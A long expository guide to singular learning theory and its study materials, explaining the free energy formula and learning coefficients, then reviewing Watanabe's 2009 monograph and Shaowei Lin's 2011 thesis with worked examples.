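# Textbooks, lecture series and courses for learning singular learning theory

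## The theory a learner has to master, and how its training materials can be compared

Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning for statistical models in which different parameters can describe the same probability distribution. Such models include neural networks, mixture models, hidden Markov models and Boltzmann machines. Sumio Watanabe, now professor emeritus at the Institute of Science Tokyo, developed the theory with students and collaborators from the end of the 1990s and set it out in the book *Algebraic geometry and statistical learning theory* (2009). Around 2020, mathematicians and statisticians at the University of Melbourne began studying it as a possible theory of deep learning. Some AI alignment researchers followed, hoping to use it to detect when a network in training acquires new structure.

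Learners piece the theory together from two textbooks by Watanabe, a few theses, recorded seminars and lectures, forum posts, problem sets and mentored programmes. These differ considerably in the mathematics they assume, and the differences are hard to judge without some idea of what the theory contains. Most of it depends on one formula, for a quantity called the free energy.

### Why the classical theory fails

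Suppose n independent data points X₁, …, Xₙ come from an unknown distribution q(x). A model supplies a distribution p(x|w) for each parameter w, which is a list of d numbers, and a prior density φ(w) weights the parameters before any data arrive. The average loss on the sample is Lₙ(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(Xᵢ|w). The distance that matters in theory is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model,

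K(w) = ∫ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x|w)] dx,

which is never negative and equals zero exactly where the model reproduces q. A problem is realisable if some parameter w₀ has K(w₀) = 0. The free energy is

Fₙ = −log ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw.

The integral is the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the model and prior together assign to the data, so Bayesian model selection picks the model with the lowest free energy.

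Nobody can compute that integral directly for a large model, and the classical approximation to it works only for regular models. A model is regular if no two parameters give the same distribution and if its Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitively the distribution responds to small changes in w, is positive definite everywhere. In AXRP's 2024 podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a Melbourne mathematician, summarized the two conditions as the requirement that changing the parameter changes the model.

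For a regular model, K(w) is approximately quadratic near w₀. The posterior then approaches a normal distribution whose width shrinks like 1/√n in each of the d directions. The integral therefore shrinks like n^(−d/2), and its negative logarithm contributes (d/2) log n to the free energy. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds the same penalty to n times the lowest loss on the sample. For regular models, the BIC differs from the free energy only by a random term of constant order, as Watanabe (2024) recalls in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*.

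Even a network with one hidden unit and two weights violates this assumption. Let the output be a·tanh(bx), model the observed y as the output plus Gaussian noise of unit variance, and suppose that the true y is only that noise. Then K(a, b) = ½a²·E[tanh²(bx)], which is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the true parameters form a cross. When a = 0, the hidden unit has no influence on the output, so b can take any value. When b = 0, the unit's activation is always zero, so a can take any value. The Fisher matrix contains averages of products of the output's derivatives with respect to a and b. On each arm of the cross, away from the centre, one derivative is zero and the matrix has rank one. At the centre, both derivatives are zero, so the matrix is zero.

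With more data, this posterior concentrates along the two arms, most heavily where they meet, rather than shrinking into an ellipse. The classical approximation is undefined here because it divides by the square root of a determinant that is now zero. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that the derivation of the BIC assumes a regular model, which a deep network is not. This undermines the familiar argument that the BIC would almost never recommend a deep network because d is so large.

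Discarding redundant parameters corrects the count when K(w₁, w₂) = w₁², because w₂ has no effect anywhere and the model really has one parameter. This does not work for the cross, where the Fisher matrix has rank zero at the centre. That would give zero effective parameters, even though K is not zero everywhere near that point. Daniel Filan, the host of the AXRP interview, described the obstacle well when he said that at some settings one can move one way or another without changing the network, but not both ways at once.

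Models that are not regular are singular. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) uses the term this way. Watanabe's usage can confuse learners, because he counts regular models as a special case of singular ones and calls the rest "strictly singular".

### The free energy formula

What should replace d/2? With n data points, the sample can hardly distinguish a parameter from the truth if K(w) is below about 1/n. Apart from the factor exp(−nLₙ(w₀)), the marginal likelihood is therefore roughly the prior volume of the set where K(w) < 1/n. Write V(ε) for the volume where K(w) < ε. Watanabe showed that, under conditions given below, there are a positive rational number λ and a whole number m ≥ 1 such that, as ε goes to zero,

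V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1),

and that the same two numbers govern the free energy:

Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + Oₚ(1).

The last term is random but stays bounded in probability as n grows. The number λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives the BIC penalty. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) cites the result as Main Theorem 6.2 of the 2009 book, where a reader can find the proof.

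Watanabe formally defines the learning coefficient λ and its multiplicity m through a zeta function, ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw, which extends to the whole complex plane except for poles at negative rational numbers. The largest pole is −λ, and its order is m. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold, or RLCT. Strictly, the RLCT is defined for a function such as K, while the learning coefficient is defined for a combination of model, truth and prior. Furman (2024), in *Singular learning theory: exercises*, notes that the two are equal when the prior is positive along the set of true parameters. Most teaching materials use the names interchangeably. Notation also varies, with θ denoting the multiplicity in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) and the parameter in Watanabe's *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022).

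Finding λ and m for K = w₁²w₂² on the unit square, with a uniform prior, needs only school calculus. This is K for the little tanh network with both weights between 0 and 1, apart from a positive factor that changes neither λ nor m. The condition K < ε means w₁w₂ < √ε. When w₁ is below √ε, every w₂ satisfies this, which gives an area of √ε. When w₁ is larger, w₂ must be below √ε/w₁, and integrating adds √ε·log(1/√ε). The total is √ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The zeta function gives the same values, since it equals 1/(2z + 1)², which has a double pole at −1/2. Here is the same calculation for two other functions, with the penalty λ log n − (m − 1) log log n at a million data points.

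| K(w₁, w₂) | Area where K < ε | λ | m | Penalty at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² (regular bowl) | πε/4 | 1 | 1 | 13.8 |
| w₁² (one idle parameter) | √ε | 1/2 | 1 | 6.9 |
| w₁²w₂² (cross) | √ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)) | 1/2 | 2 | 4.3 |

At ε = 1/1,000,000 the cross has about ten thousand times the area of the bowl, and these extra nearly correct parameters lower its free energy. The penalties are accurate only up to bounded terms, which could easily outweigh the gap between 6.9 and 4.3 at this sample size. Many introductions leave out the multiplicity's contribution, which grows like log log n.

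In the realisable case, λ is at most d/2 if the prior is positive on the true parameters. Watanabe notes that Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice built from the Fisher matrix, is zero at the singularities and raises λ to d/2 or more. He also shows that the expected loss of Bayesian prediction on new data exceeds the lowest possible loss by about λ/n, so a smaller learning coefficient means better prediction as well as a smaller penalty.

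Unlike d/2, λ depends on the true function. If that function in the tanh example were a₀·tanh(b₀x) with neither weight zero, K would have an ordinary quadratic minimum at (a₀, b₀), and λ would be 1. But if a₀ = b₀ = 0.1 and the inputs have unit variance, it takes about twenty thousand data points to distinguish the function reliably from zero. Until then, the free energy behaves much as if both true weights were zero, at the centre of the cross. In one of Furman's exercises, the learner sees this effect numerically. The effect is the best answer to the objection that exactly singular parameters have measure zero and so should never matter in practice.

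The proofs assume that the parameter set is compact, that the log likelihood ratio is analytic in w, and that the problem is either realisable or has relatively finite variance. Relatively finite variance means that the mean square of the log likelihood ratio log [p(x|w₀)/p(x|w)] stays below a constant multiple of its mean, where w₀ is now the best available parameter. Without this property, the free energy can behave differently. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data, which matters to anyone applying the theory to language models.

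### What a learner has to know

Murfet and colleagues wrote that the theory requires Bayesian statistics, empirical processes and algebraic geometry. It also requires real and complex analysis. Each subject is used at an identifiable step of the argument.

Bayesian statistics provides the posterior and the marginal likelihood and explains why they matter. Algebraic geometry describes the shape of K. Hironaka's theorem on resolution of singularities guarantees a change of coordinates w = g(u) that makes K locally a product of powers, u₁^(2k₁)···u_d^(2k_d). The prior and the Jacobian of the change together contribute u₁^(h₁)···u_d^(h_d) times a positive factor. The learning coefficient is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ) over all coordinates and all local patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that attain it. For the bowl, setting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns w₁² +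 w₂² into u²(1 + v²) with Jacobian u, and (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as in the table. A learner can use the theorem without being able to prove it, but finding the coordinates for a serious model is harder. For example, *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (Drton, Gross and colleagues, 2025) is a research paper whose main result is the exact learning coefficients for one widely used family of models.

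The next step uses analysis to derive the volume result from the result about K. The zeta function is the Mellin transform of the density of volume at each level of K, so a pole of order m at −λ produces the factor ε^λ(−log ε)^(m−1) in the volume. A learner who has never used analytic continuation will have to take this step on trust.

Everything so far concerns K, which nobody observes. The sample gives only an empirical version, Kₙ(w) = Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w₀), and the difference between the two, scaled in the natural way, becomes 0/0 on the set of true parameters. In the new coordinates the quotient is well defined, and Kₙ equals u^(2k) − u^k ξₙ(u)/√n, where u^k abbreviates the product of powers and ξₙ is a random function that converges to a Gaussian process. This convergence holds for all u at once by empirical process theory, and it is much stronger than convergence of the average at each fixed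 w, which is easy to check. Furman warns that the gap between the two kinds of convergence is highly nontrivial and that Watanabe's 2009 book spends considerable time closing it.

Applied work requires other skills. Researchers usually want the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is λ restricted to a neighbourhood of one parameter, such as a trained network's weights. They estimate it by drawing random samples near those weights, so a learner needs some knowledge of Markov chain sampling and of how to train networks. A learner also needs to be careful when applying the theory to training. In the AXRP interview, Murfet says that the theory describes how a Bayesian posterior changes as data accumulate, and that there is so far no rigorous justification for carrying its predictions over to training by stochastic gradient descent.

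### How to compare the materials

Someone deciding whether to spend weeks on a book or a course can ask:

1. For whom did the author write it?
2. What does it use without teaching, whether or not the author mentions it?
3. Which results does the author prove, which does he or she cite, and which are absent?
4. Are there exercises, and do they have solutions?
5. What can a learner do afterwards: follow the proof, find λ for a small model, estimate the LLC of a real network, begin research?

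Stated prerequisites are a poor guide to actual ones. In a review of *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* for the International Association for Pattern Recognition, Loménie acknowledged Watanabe's efforts to reach non-mathematicians but still expected ordinary practitioners to need a great deal of time to work through the demonstrations. Some guides are more explicit about prerequisites and separate readers by background from the start. *Learn about SLT*, a reading path from the research organisation Timaeus, has a theoretical route for people with a background in mathematics, physics or statistical learning theory and an applied route for those who know machine learning.

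An author can state the free energy formula in a line, derive it for a K that is already a product of powers, or prove it in full, and a learner could finish any of the three believing they had covered it. Exercises are the quickest way for learners to find out how much they understand. Furman wrote his exercises because he found worked examples much easier to learn from than the theorems in full generality, but he expects people to have read an introduction or watched the lectures first.

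The main materials, in order of appearance, are below; GreaterWrong's *singular learning theory* index supplies the dates of the forum posts.

- 2009: Watanabe's monograph from Cambridge University Press, which learners call the grey book.
- 2011: Shaowei Lin's thesis on computing the learning coefficient.
- 2018: Watanabe's *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics*, the green book. The Alignment Forum's *singular learning theory* page lists both books as the reference texts.
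- 2021: Watanabe's Tokyo course, with a syllabus from the Institute of Science Tokyo, and Liam Carroll's master's thesis, written under Murfet, whose circle in Melbourne also ran the metauni seminars.
- January 2023: Jesse Hoogland's introductory post, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*.
- June 2023: the first posts of Carroll's *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, and a summit that produced many hours of recorded lectures.
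- October 2023: the launch of Timaeus, which Hoogland (2024) describes in *Timaeus's First Four Months*; its reading path and notebooks came later.
- August 2024: Furman's exercises.
- Undated: an online text called *Singular Learning Theory*, which adapts Watanabe's books and adds solutions and problems from Joe Suzuki's exercise book; and MATS's *Developmental Interpretability* stream, in which Timaeus researchers mentor newcomers.
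- Up to 2026: university courses, fellowships and intensive programmes.

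## Watanabe's 2009 monograph and its proofs

Watanabe's 286-page *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, the grey book, contains the proof of the free energy formula that later teaching materials rely on. He had derived the formula ten years earlier in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation* (1999), using Sato's b-function. In a companion paper, *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, he added the bounds 0 < λ ≤ d/2 and 1 ≤ m ≤ d. Those papers gave the free energy up to a constant. In the book he also works out how the remaining term varies randomly between samples, which accounts for much of the extra mathematics.

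### The eight chapters

Watanabe divides the book as follows.

| Chapter | Pages | Subjects | Place in the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | 1–47 | Statistical learning, probability, four main formulas | Overview |
| 2. Singularity theory | 48–76 | Analytic functions, singularities, resolution, manifolds | Statement of Hironaka's theorem |
| 3. Algebraic geometry | 77–104 | Rings, ideals, projective space, blow-ups | How to find the new coordinates |
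| 4. Zeta function and singular integral | 105–132 | Schwartz distributions, Mellin transform | Prior volume near the true parameters |
| 5. Empirical processes | 133–157 | Convergence of random functions | Limit of the sampling noise |
| 6. Singular learning theory | 158–216 | Standard form, free energy, prediction errors | Main proofs |
| 7. Singular learning machines | 217–248 | Neural networks, mixtures, Bayesian networks, hidden Markov models | Applications |
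| 8. Singular statistics | 249–276 | Information criteria, hypothesis tests, sampling | Applications |

Chapters 2 to 5 cover four subjects, each of which could fill a university course, in 110 pages. Their order can puzzle a newcomer. Hironaka's theorem appears in chapter 2, but blow-ups, which produce the coordinates in the theorem, are not covered until chapter 3. Chapter 6 then uses material from chapter 5 before material from chapter 4. Chapter 1 gives the argument without the details, and in the *Introduction* Watanabe (2009) refers readers who are new to probability to a summary in section 1.6.

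Watanabe (2009) lists the book's four main results in the *Preface*. The log likelihood ratio of any singular model has a common standard form. The largest pole of the zeta function determines the free energy. Certain equations relate errors on new data to errors on the training data without requiring knowledge of the true distribution. Finally, the training and generalisation errors are symmetric in maximum likelihood estimation. Of these, the proof of the free energy formula uses only the standard form and the largest pole.

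### What a model must satisfy

Applying the theorem in chapter 6 to a model requires checking the theorem's assumptions, such as compactness and analyticity. The appendix to *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* is a useful example because it checks them one at a time. The data in the appendix are normal with a mean that is a polynomial in the parameters, so the log density ratio is also a polynomial in the parameters, and analyticity follows almost immediately.

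The assumption that the parameter space is compact matters. In mixtures of normal distributions with unbounded parameters, the log likelihood ratio can grow like log log n, a result that *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) cites from earlier statistical work. The multiplicity's term in the free energy is of the same order.

A small model is enough to follow the whole proof. Let y be normal with variance ½ and mean μ(w) = w₁² − w₂³, and suppose the true mean is zero. Then K(w) = μ(w)², and the true parameters form the curve w₁² = w₂³, which is smooth except for a sharp point, or cusp, at the origin.

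### Resolution: turning K into a product of powers

Hironaka's theorem concerns any real analytic function that is zero at some point without being zero everywhere nearby. It guarantees a manifold U and an analytic map w = g(u) from U onto a neighbourhood of that point. Around each point of U there are coordinates in which the function is plus or minus a product of powers, and the Jacobian of g is another product of powers times a factor that is never zero. Since K is never negative, its exponents are even and its sign is plus, so Watanabe writes

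K(g(u)) = u^(2k), with Jacobian b(u)·u^h.

Here u^(2k) again stands for a product over all coordinates. The map is also proper, meaning that the points of U lying over a compact set form a compact set. Finitely many coordinate patches therefore cover those points, and the proof can treat the patches one at a time.

In the example, K is not yet a product of powers at the cusp. A blow-up replaces a point by the set of directions through it. Setting w₁ = r·w₂, where r records the direction, gives

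μ = w₂²(r² − w₂).

This is better but still not a product, because the curve w₂ = r² touches the line w₂ = 0. Two more blow-ups separate them. The combined change of coordinates is w₁ = s³t and w₂ = s²t, and substitution gives

μ = s⁶t²(1 − t), with Jacobian s⁴t.

K is the square of this, s¹²t⁴(1 − t)². The ratio (h + 1)/(2k) is 5/12 for s, 2/4 for t and 1/2 for 1 − t. No other patch gives a value below 5/12, and no patch has two coordinates that attain it, so λ = 5/12 and m = 1. The local value at a smooth point of the curve is 1/2, so the cusp is slightly favoured because it has a larger volume of nearly correct parameters around it.

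Watanabe states and uses Hironaka's theorem without giving a proof, which would need a book of its own. He cites Hironaka's work from the 1960s. His 2009 paper *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem* also cites Atiyah's 1970 article on resolution and distributions, which is closer to how Watanabe uses the theorem. Readers need to be comfortable with manifolds, coordinate patches and the change-of-variables formula for integrals.

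The learning coefficient is the smallest local value over the whole set of true parameters, as *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) explains, citing Theorem 2.4 and Definition 2.7 of the book. If the prior is zero at some true parameters, a single resolution has to put both K and the prior into this form, as *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) makes explicit. Exponent notation also varies between texts. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) uses k for the full exponent of the function, so its formula is (h + 1)/k where Watanabe's is (h + 1)/(2k).

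Trained algebraic geometers may confuse the real log canonical threshold with the complex one, which most of their literature concerns. *On the Divisorial Geometry of Volume Asymptotics of Sublevel Sets* (2026) credits Saito with showing that the two can differ. They differ even for a regular model with three parameters, where K = w₁² + w₂² + w₃². The real threshold is 3/2, which is the correct d/2, while the complex one is 1.

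### The standard form of the log likelihood ratio

The proof also has to control Kₙ, the empirical version of K. Write f(x, w) for the log density ratio log [q(x)/p(x|w)]. Its average over the true distribution is K(w), and its average over the sample is Kₙ(w). In the cusp example,

f(y, w) = (y − μ)² − y² = μ² − 2μy,

and summing over the sample gives

nKₙ = nμ² − √n·μ·ξₙ, with ξₙ = (2/√n)·Σ yᵢ.

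The random quantity ξₙ is normal with mean zero and variance 2. Since μ is a product of powers in the coordinates s and t, apart from a factor that the coordinates can absorb near any given point, this is already the standard form. Watanabe proves that every model satisfying his assumptions can be written in the same way:

nKₙ(g(u)) = n·u^(2k) − √n·u^k·ξₙ(u).

In general, ξₙ depends on u. The hard part is to show that u^k divides f(x, g(u)) for every x, when resolution has only arranged for u^(2k) to be the average of f. The argument starts from the fact that e^(−f) = p(x|w)/q(x), which has average 1 over the true distribution. Therefore

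K(w) = E[f + e^(−f) − 1].

For small f, the expression inside the brackets is close to f²/2. The mean square of f is therefore at most a constant times K = u^(2k), so f shrinks at least as fast as u^k. An analytic function that shrinks this fast is divisible by u^k, so f = u^k·a(x, u) for some analytic a whose average is u^k. Setting ξₙ(u) = (1/√n)·Σ [u^k − a(Xᵢ, u)] then gives the standard form.

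The algebra in this step is short, but the analysis is less elementary. Because f is a power series in u whose coefficients are functions of x, a reader must know what it means for such a series to converge in a space of functions. Chapter 5 covers these series, so someone who has read only chapters 2 and 3 before chapter 6 will get stuck here.

The proof also relies on realisability here. If no parameter gives the true distribution, the log density ratio f has to compare p(x|w) with the density at the best available parameter, and the average of e^(−f) need not be 1. For example, suppose the model is a normal distribution in the plane centred at an unknown point on the unit circle, while the true distribution is centred at the origin. Every point on the circle fits equally well on average, but different points give different distributions. The log density ratio between two of these distributions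 has mean zero and a positive mean square, so the mean square cannot be bounded by a constant times the mean. The posterior concentrates near the point on the circle closest to the sample mean, and the free energy gains a random term of order √n, which is far larger than λ log n when n is large.

### The noise converges to a Gaussian process

At any fixed u, the function ξₙ(u) is a normalised sum of independent terms, so the ordinary central limit theorem applies. The free energy, however, involves an integral over all u, which requires more than convergence at each point. For example, a function equal to 1 between 0 and 1/n, and to 0 elsewhere, converges to 0 at every fixed positive point, but its maximum is always 1. If ξₙ had similar narrow spikes whose heights grew with n, they could dominate the integral.

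Watanabe therefore needs ξₙ to converge as a random function, with its whole graph approaching that of a Gaussian process ξ. The little tanh network from the previous section shows what such a process looks like. On the arm of the cross where a = 0 and b is positive,

ξₙ(b) = √2·(1/√n)·Σ yᵢ·tanh(bxᵢ) / √E[tanh²(bx)].

Each b gives a different random variable with variance 2, and nearby values of b give strongly correlated variables. At b = 0 the expression is 0/0, but as b tends to zero, tanh(bx) behaves like bx, so the factor b cancels and the limit is an ordinary average of xᵢyᵢ. Resolution of singularities makes this cancellation possible in general.

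*Empirical processes* (2009), the book's 25-page fifth chapter, supplies the convergence theorem. The argument again relies mainly on the power series. Analyticity makes the coefficients shrink fast enough for Watanabe to control the entire sum through them, and so to rule out spikes. He takes the general theory of convergence in function spaces from outside the book, and this is the background a typical machine learning student is least likely to have. *Evidence bounds in singular models* (2020) describes the corresponding passage of Watanabe's 2018 book as heuristic, so learners who want this step in full have good reason to return to the 2009 book.

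### From the poles to log n

Parameters far from the truth contribute an exponentially small amount to the marginal likelihood, so only the region where K is small matters. Let v(t) be the density of prior volume at the level K = t. Without the noise, the marginal likelihood, after division by the likelihood at the truth, would be

∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw = ∫ e^(−nt) v(t) dt.

In physics, this is the relation between a partition function and a density of states, and *Statistical inference for quantum singular models* (2024) presents the step in those terms. The integral on the right is the Laplace transform of v. The zeta function, as the Mellin transform of the same density, equals ∫ t^z v(t) dt. It is easier to calculate because the power of a product is a product of powers. In the cusp example, the part of the zeta function that depends on s is

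∫₀¹ s^(12z+4) ds = 1/(12z + 5),

with a pole at −5/12. Inverting the Mellin transform turns a largest pole at −λ of order m into

v(t) ≈ c·t^(λ−1)·(−log t)^(m−1) for small t.

Its Laplace transform is of order n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1), and the negative logarithm of the transform is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant.

The noise has to go back in. Substituting t = τ/n, where t = u^(2k), turns the standard form into τ − √τ·ξₙ(u), provided that u^k is positive. The explicit factors of n have disappeared, so the noise cannot change the coefficients of log n and log log n. It only affects the remaining term, which converges to

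−log ∫∫ τ^(λ−1)·exp(−τ + √τ·ξ(u)) dτ du,

up to a constant. The integral over u runs over the part of the resolved true set where the smallest ratio occurs, with a weighting that the resolution determines.

Because ξ depends on u, Watanabe needs to know where the volume at level t lies as well as how much there is. This is why the book has a chapter with Schwartz distributions, which are generalised functions such as Dirac's delta. On his web page *Schwartz distribution*, he says that the zeta function, the density of volume and the partition function are connected as distributions, and calls this connection the way from algebraic geometry to statistical learning theory.

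Chapter 4 contains the calculation for products of powers, which a reader who knows poles and residues from complex analysis can check by hand. The b-function, one of the chapter's more advanced topics, gives another way to continue the zeta function past its poles, but the main argument does not depend on it. *Evidence bounds in singular models* derives the expansion with probabilistic tools instead of the Mellin transform, an approach that may suit statisticians better.

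### Prediction errors and applications

The rest of *Singular learning theory*, the long sixth chapter, concerns prediction. Bayesian prediction averages the model over the posterior, while Gibbs prediction uses a single parameter drawn from it. Each has an error on the training data and an error on new data. With the ordinary posterior, and ignoring smaller terms, Watanabe's equations of state say that

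Bayes generalisation − Bayes training = Gibbs generalisation − Gibbs training = 2(Gibbs training − Bayes training),

where each term is an expected error. The right-hand side involves no error on new data, which makes the equations useful in practice and led to WAIC. Readers without the book can follow a closely related proof in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007). Watanabe outlines it there in five steps and moves the technical lemmas to an appendix.

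The result on maximum likelihood follows quickly from the standard form. Let ρ = √n·u^k. The quantity to minimise is then ρ² − ρξ, which has its minimum of −ξ²/4 at ρ = ξ/2, provided that ρ can have the same sign as ξ. The fitted parameter therefore has a lower loss than the truth on the sample, by ξ²/(4n), and a higher loss on new data, by ρ²/n, which is the same amount. If ξ varies over the true set, maximum likelihood selects a fit where this gain is largest, and the error on new data is correspondingly large. In the cusp example, ξ has variance 2, so maximum likelihood has an expected excess loss of 1/(2n), compared with 5/(12n) for Bayesian prediction.

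Chapter 7 covers particular models. It also contains Theorem 7.4, on Jeffreys' prior, and a section on models whose log density ratio is not analytic. These include some normal mixtures, for which *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* relies on section 7.8.

In chapter 8, *Singular statistics*, Watanabe (2009) first shows that no estimation method is best for every problem and concludes that statisticians need ways to evaluate models. He then covers information criteria, hypothesis tests whose null hypothesis is a singular point of the larger model, Markov chain sampling and variational approximation. He ends with a comparison that could have been useful earlier. Regular theory combines a quadratic approximation with a central limit theorem for parameters, while singular theory combines resolution with a central limit theorem for functions.

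### Whether a newcomer can read it

Watanabe writes in the preface that "No specialized mathematical knowledge is necessary to read this book", because each chapter introduces the concepts it uses. He says readers need only a mathematical mind.

Reviewers disagree about this, roughly according to their backgrounds. Shaowei Lin, who wrote his thesis on computing learning coefficients, called Watanabe's book "a pleasure to read" in *Mathematical Reviews*. Booksellers selected that line as praise, and Lin knew the field. Nicolas Loménie, a pattern recognition practitioner who reviewed the book for the IAPR, recommended it mostly to mathematicians. He complained that it had no worked application to a real recognition system, and thought its practical value was still unproven. He also expected that a small, dedicated team would have to investigate it thoroughly, which is roughly what happened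 in Melbourne a decade later.

Timaeus warns in *Learn about SLT* that Watanabe's book is "not an easy book to read" and that its background chapters go rather quickly. Two anonymous customers make similar complaints in online reviews. One reports typographical errors in formulas and steps labelled "easy" that are seldom easy, and suggests a background in measure theory, differential geometry and abstract algebra. The other knew plenty of algebraic geometry but found the statistical examples in chapter 1 tedious and unmotivated. Anonymous comments are weak evidence, but these are specific and suggest that people get stuck in different places.

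Watanabe's claim is defensible only in a narrow sense. He defines his terms, but a definition and a few examples don't give a newcomer enough practice to follow a proof that combines four subjects. The title is also misleading about which subject matters most. A reader who accepts Hironaka's theorem and learns to do blow-ups on small examples can follow chapter 6 with very little algebraic geometry, but not without real analysis, measure-theoretic probability and some complex analysis. A mathematics student who has taken those courses could reasonably read chapter 1 and then chapter 6, going back to the background chapters as needed. Someone who mainly trains networks would do better to start elsewhere.

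### What the book leaves out

The book has worked examples but no exercises, which is a serious drawback for anyone studying alone. Readers can make their own by changing the examples. For instance, replacing w₂³ with w₂⁵ in the cusp requires more blow-ups and gives λ = 7/20.

The main theorems, proved in chapter 6, also assume that the true distribution is realisable, meaning that the model can represent it. Chapter 7 discusses how singularities affect learning when it cannot. Watanabe (2010) extended the equations of state to regular models that do not contain the true distribution, and other work of his from that year introduced the renormalisability condition for singular ones. Relatively finite variance, the condition that learners now encounter, comes from the 2018 book. Readers who want to apply the theory to language models will therefore need the later work too.

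Computing λ is another gap. Watanabe wrote in 1999 that resolution allows λ and m to be calculated algorithmically. This is true in principle but helps little with a large network, because the number of patches and blow-ups can grow very quickly with the number of parameters. As late as 2026, *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* treated the case of two parameters as a research problem and described the literature on real thresholds as sparse. Newton polyhedra, which Lin's thesis covers, provide a shortcut for some models. A statistician also cannot simply estimate the true distribution and insert it into a formula, because λ is not a continuous function of that distribution. In the cusp example, moving the true mean from zero to any other value, however small, changes λ from 5/12 to 1/2.

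Finally, the book has no theory of training by gradient descent. Chapter 8 covers ways to sample from or approximate a posterior, and the maximum likelihood results concern the exact best fit to the data. A network's weights after a limited number of noisy gradient steps are generally neither a posterior sample nor the exact best fit.

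## Shaowei Lin's 2011 thesis on computing the learning coefficient

Watanabe's 2009 book explains what λ is but gives readers few practical ways to find it. Lin addresses that problem in his 2011 thesis, *Algebraic Methods for Evaluating Integrals in Bayesian Statistics*. He cites Watanabe for the free energy formula and focuses on calculating the marginal likelihood integral's exact value for small samples, and its λ, multiplicity and constant factor for large ones.

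Lin wrote the thesis at Berkeley under Bernd Sturmfels, whose group worked on algebraic statistics, the study of models whose probabilities are polynomials in the parameters. The field had mostly used algebra to maximise likelihoods, which means solving equations involving derivatives. Lin wanted to apply algebra to integrals too. His motivating example is 100 coin tosses that give 53 heads. The best-fitting biased coin has a likelihood of 9.4 × 10⁻³¹, against 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ for a fair coin, so maximum likelihood favours the biased coin. The marginal likelihood, which averages the likelihood over all possible biases, is only 1.2 × 10⁻³¹, so by this measure the fair coin is favoured by nearly seven to one.

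Chapter 1 introduces the theory and states the main results. Chapter 2, on exact integration, is joint work that Lin, Sturmfels and Xu (2009) had already published as *Marginal Likelihood Integrals for Mixtures of Independence Models*. For these mixtures the likelihood is a polynomial, and each of its terms integrates to a ratio of factorials, so with a uniform prior the marginal likelihood is a rational number. The number of terms can be very large, reaching 3,892,097 for one 4 × 4 table of 40 observations. For a smaller model, the computation took 3.3 seconds with 110 data points and 98 seconds with 300, and Lin estimated more than 13 days for 5,000. He recommends using exact values mainly to judge approximations. In one such check, the exact values agreed with a learning coefficient of 3/4 for a model with three parameters, for which the corresponding coefficient in the BIC is 3/2.

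Chapter 3 derives the large-sample expansion from the zeta function and allows for parameter sets with boundaries. Chapter 4 contains the methods for finding λ, and chapter 5 gives algorithms for the constant factor and the smaller terms. Someone who only wants to find λ can read chapter 1 and the first two sections of chapter 4.

### Replacing K with an ideal

K contains logarithms, and general algorithms for resolving singularities are very slow on such functions. Lin avoids the logarithms for models he calls regularly parametrized. In these models, the parameters w affect the distribution only through functions u₁(w), …, u_k(w), whose values would themselves parametrize a regular model. The u's can be the outcome probabilities in a model with finitely many outcomes, and they are the means and covariances in a Gaussian model.

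Let û be the true value of u. As a function of u, K is approximately quadratic near û, with a positive definite matrix of second derivatives. Near any true parameter there are therefore positive constants c and C with

c·Σ(uᵢ(w) − ûᵢ)² ≤ K(w) ≤ C·Σ(uᵢ(w) − ûᵢ)².

The prior volume where K < ε then lies between the volumes where the sum of squares is below ε/C and below ε/c. Constant factors in ε change neither λ nor m, so both can be computed from the sum of squares instead of K. Lin traces the idea to a conversation with Watanabe in September 2008. It covered only discrete models until 2010, when the statistician Mathias Drton asked Lin whether it would also work for Gaussian models.

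The functions uᵢ − ûᵢ may still be hard to work with, but ideals let us replace them with simpler ones. The ideal generated by f₁, …, f_r, written ⟨f₁, …, f_r⟩, is the set of all combinations h₁f₁ + … + h_rf_r, where the h's can be any analytic functions. Different lists can generate the same ideal, just as different pairs of vectors can span the same plane. An example comes from *Singular learning theory*, Lin's slides for a December 2011 talk at the American Institute of Mathematics. The ideal ⟨y − x², y⟩ contains x², the difference of its generators, so it equals ⟨x², y⟩. It does not contain x, because setting y = 0 turns every member into a multiple of x².

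Lin proves that if two lists of functions, fᵢ and gⱼ, generate the same ideal, their sums of squares have the same λ and m. Each gⱼ is a combination of the fᵢ with coefficients that are bounded on a compact set, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds Σgⱼ² by a constant times Σfᵢ². The same argument gives the reverse bound. For example, y − x² and y generate the same ideal as x² and y, so (y − x²)² + y² can be replaced with x⁴ + y². The two terms involve separate variables, so their learning coefficients add, giving λ = 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4.

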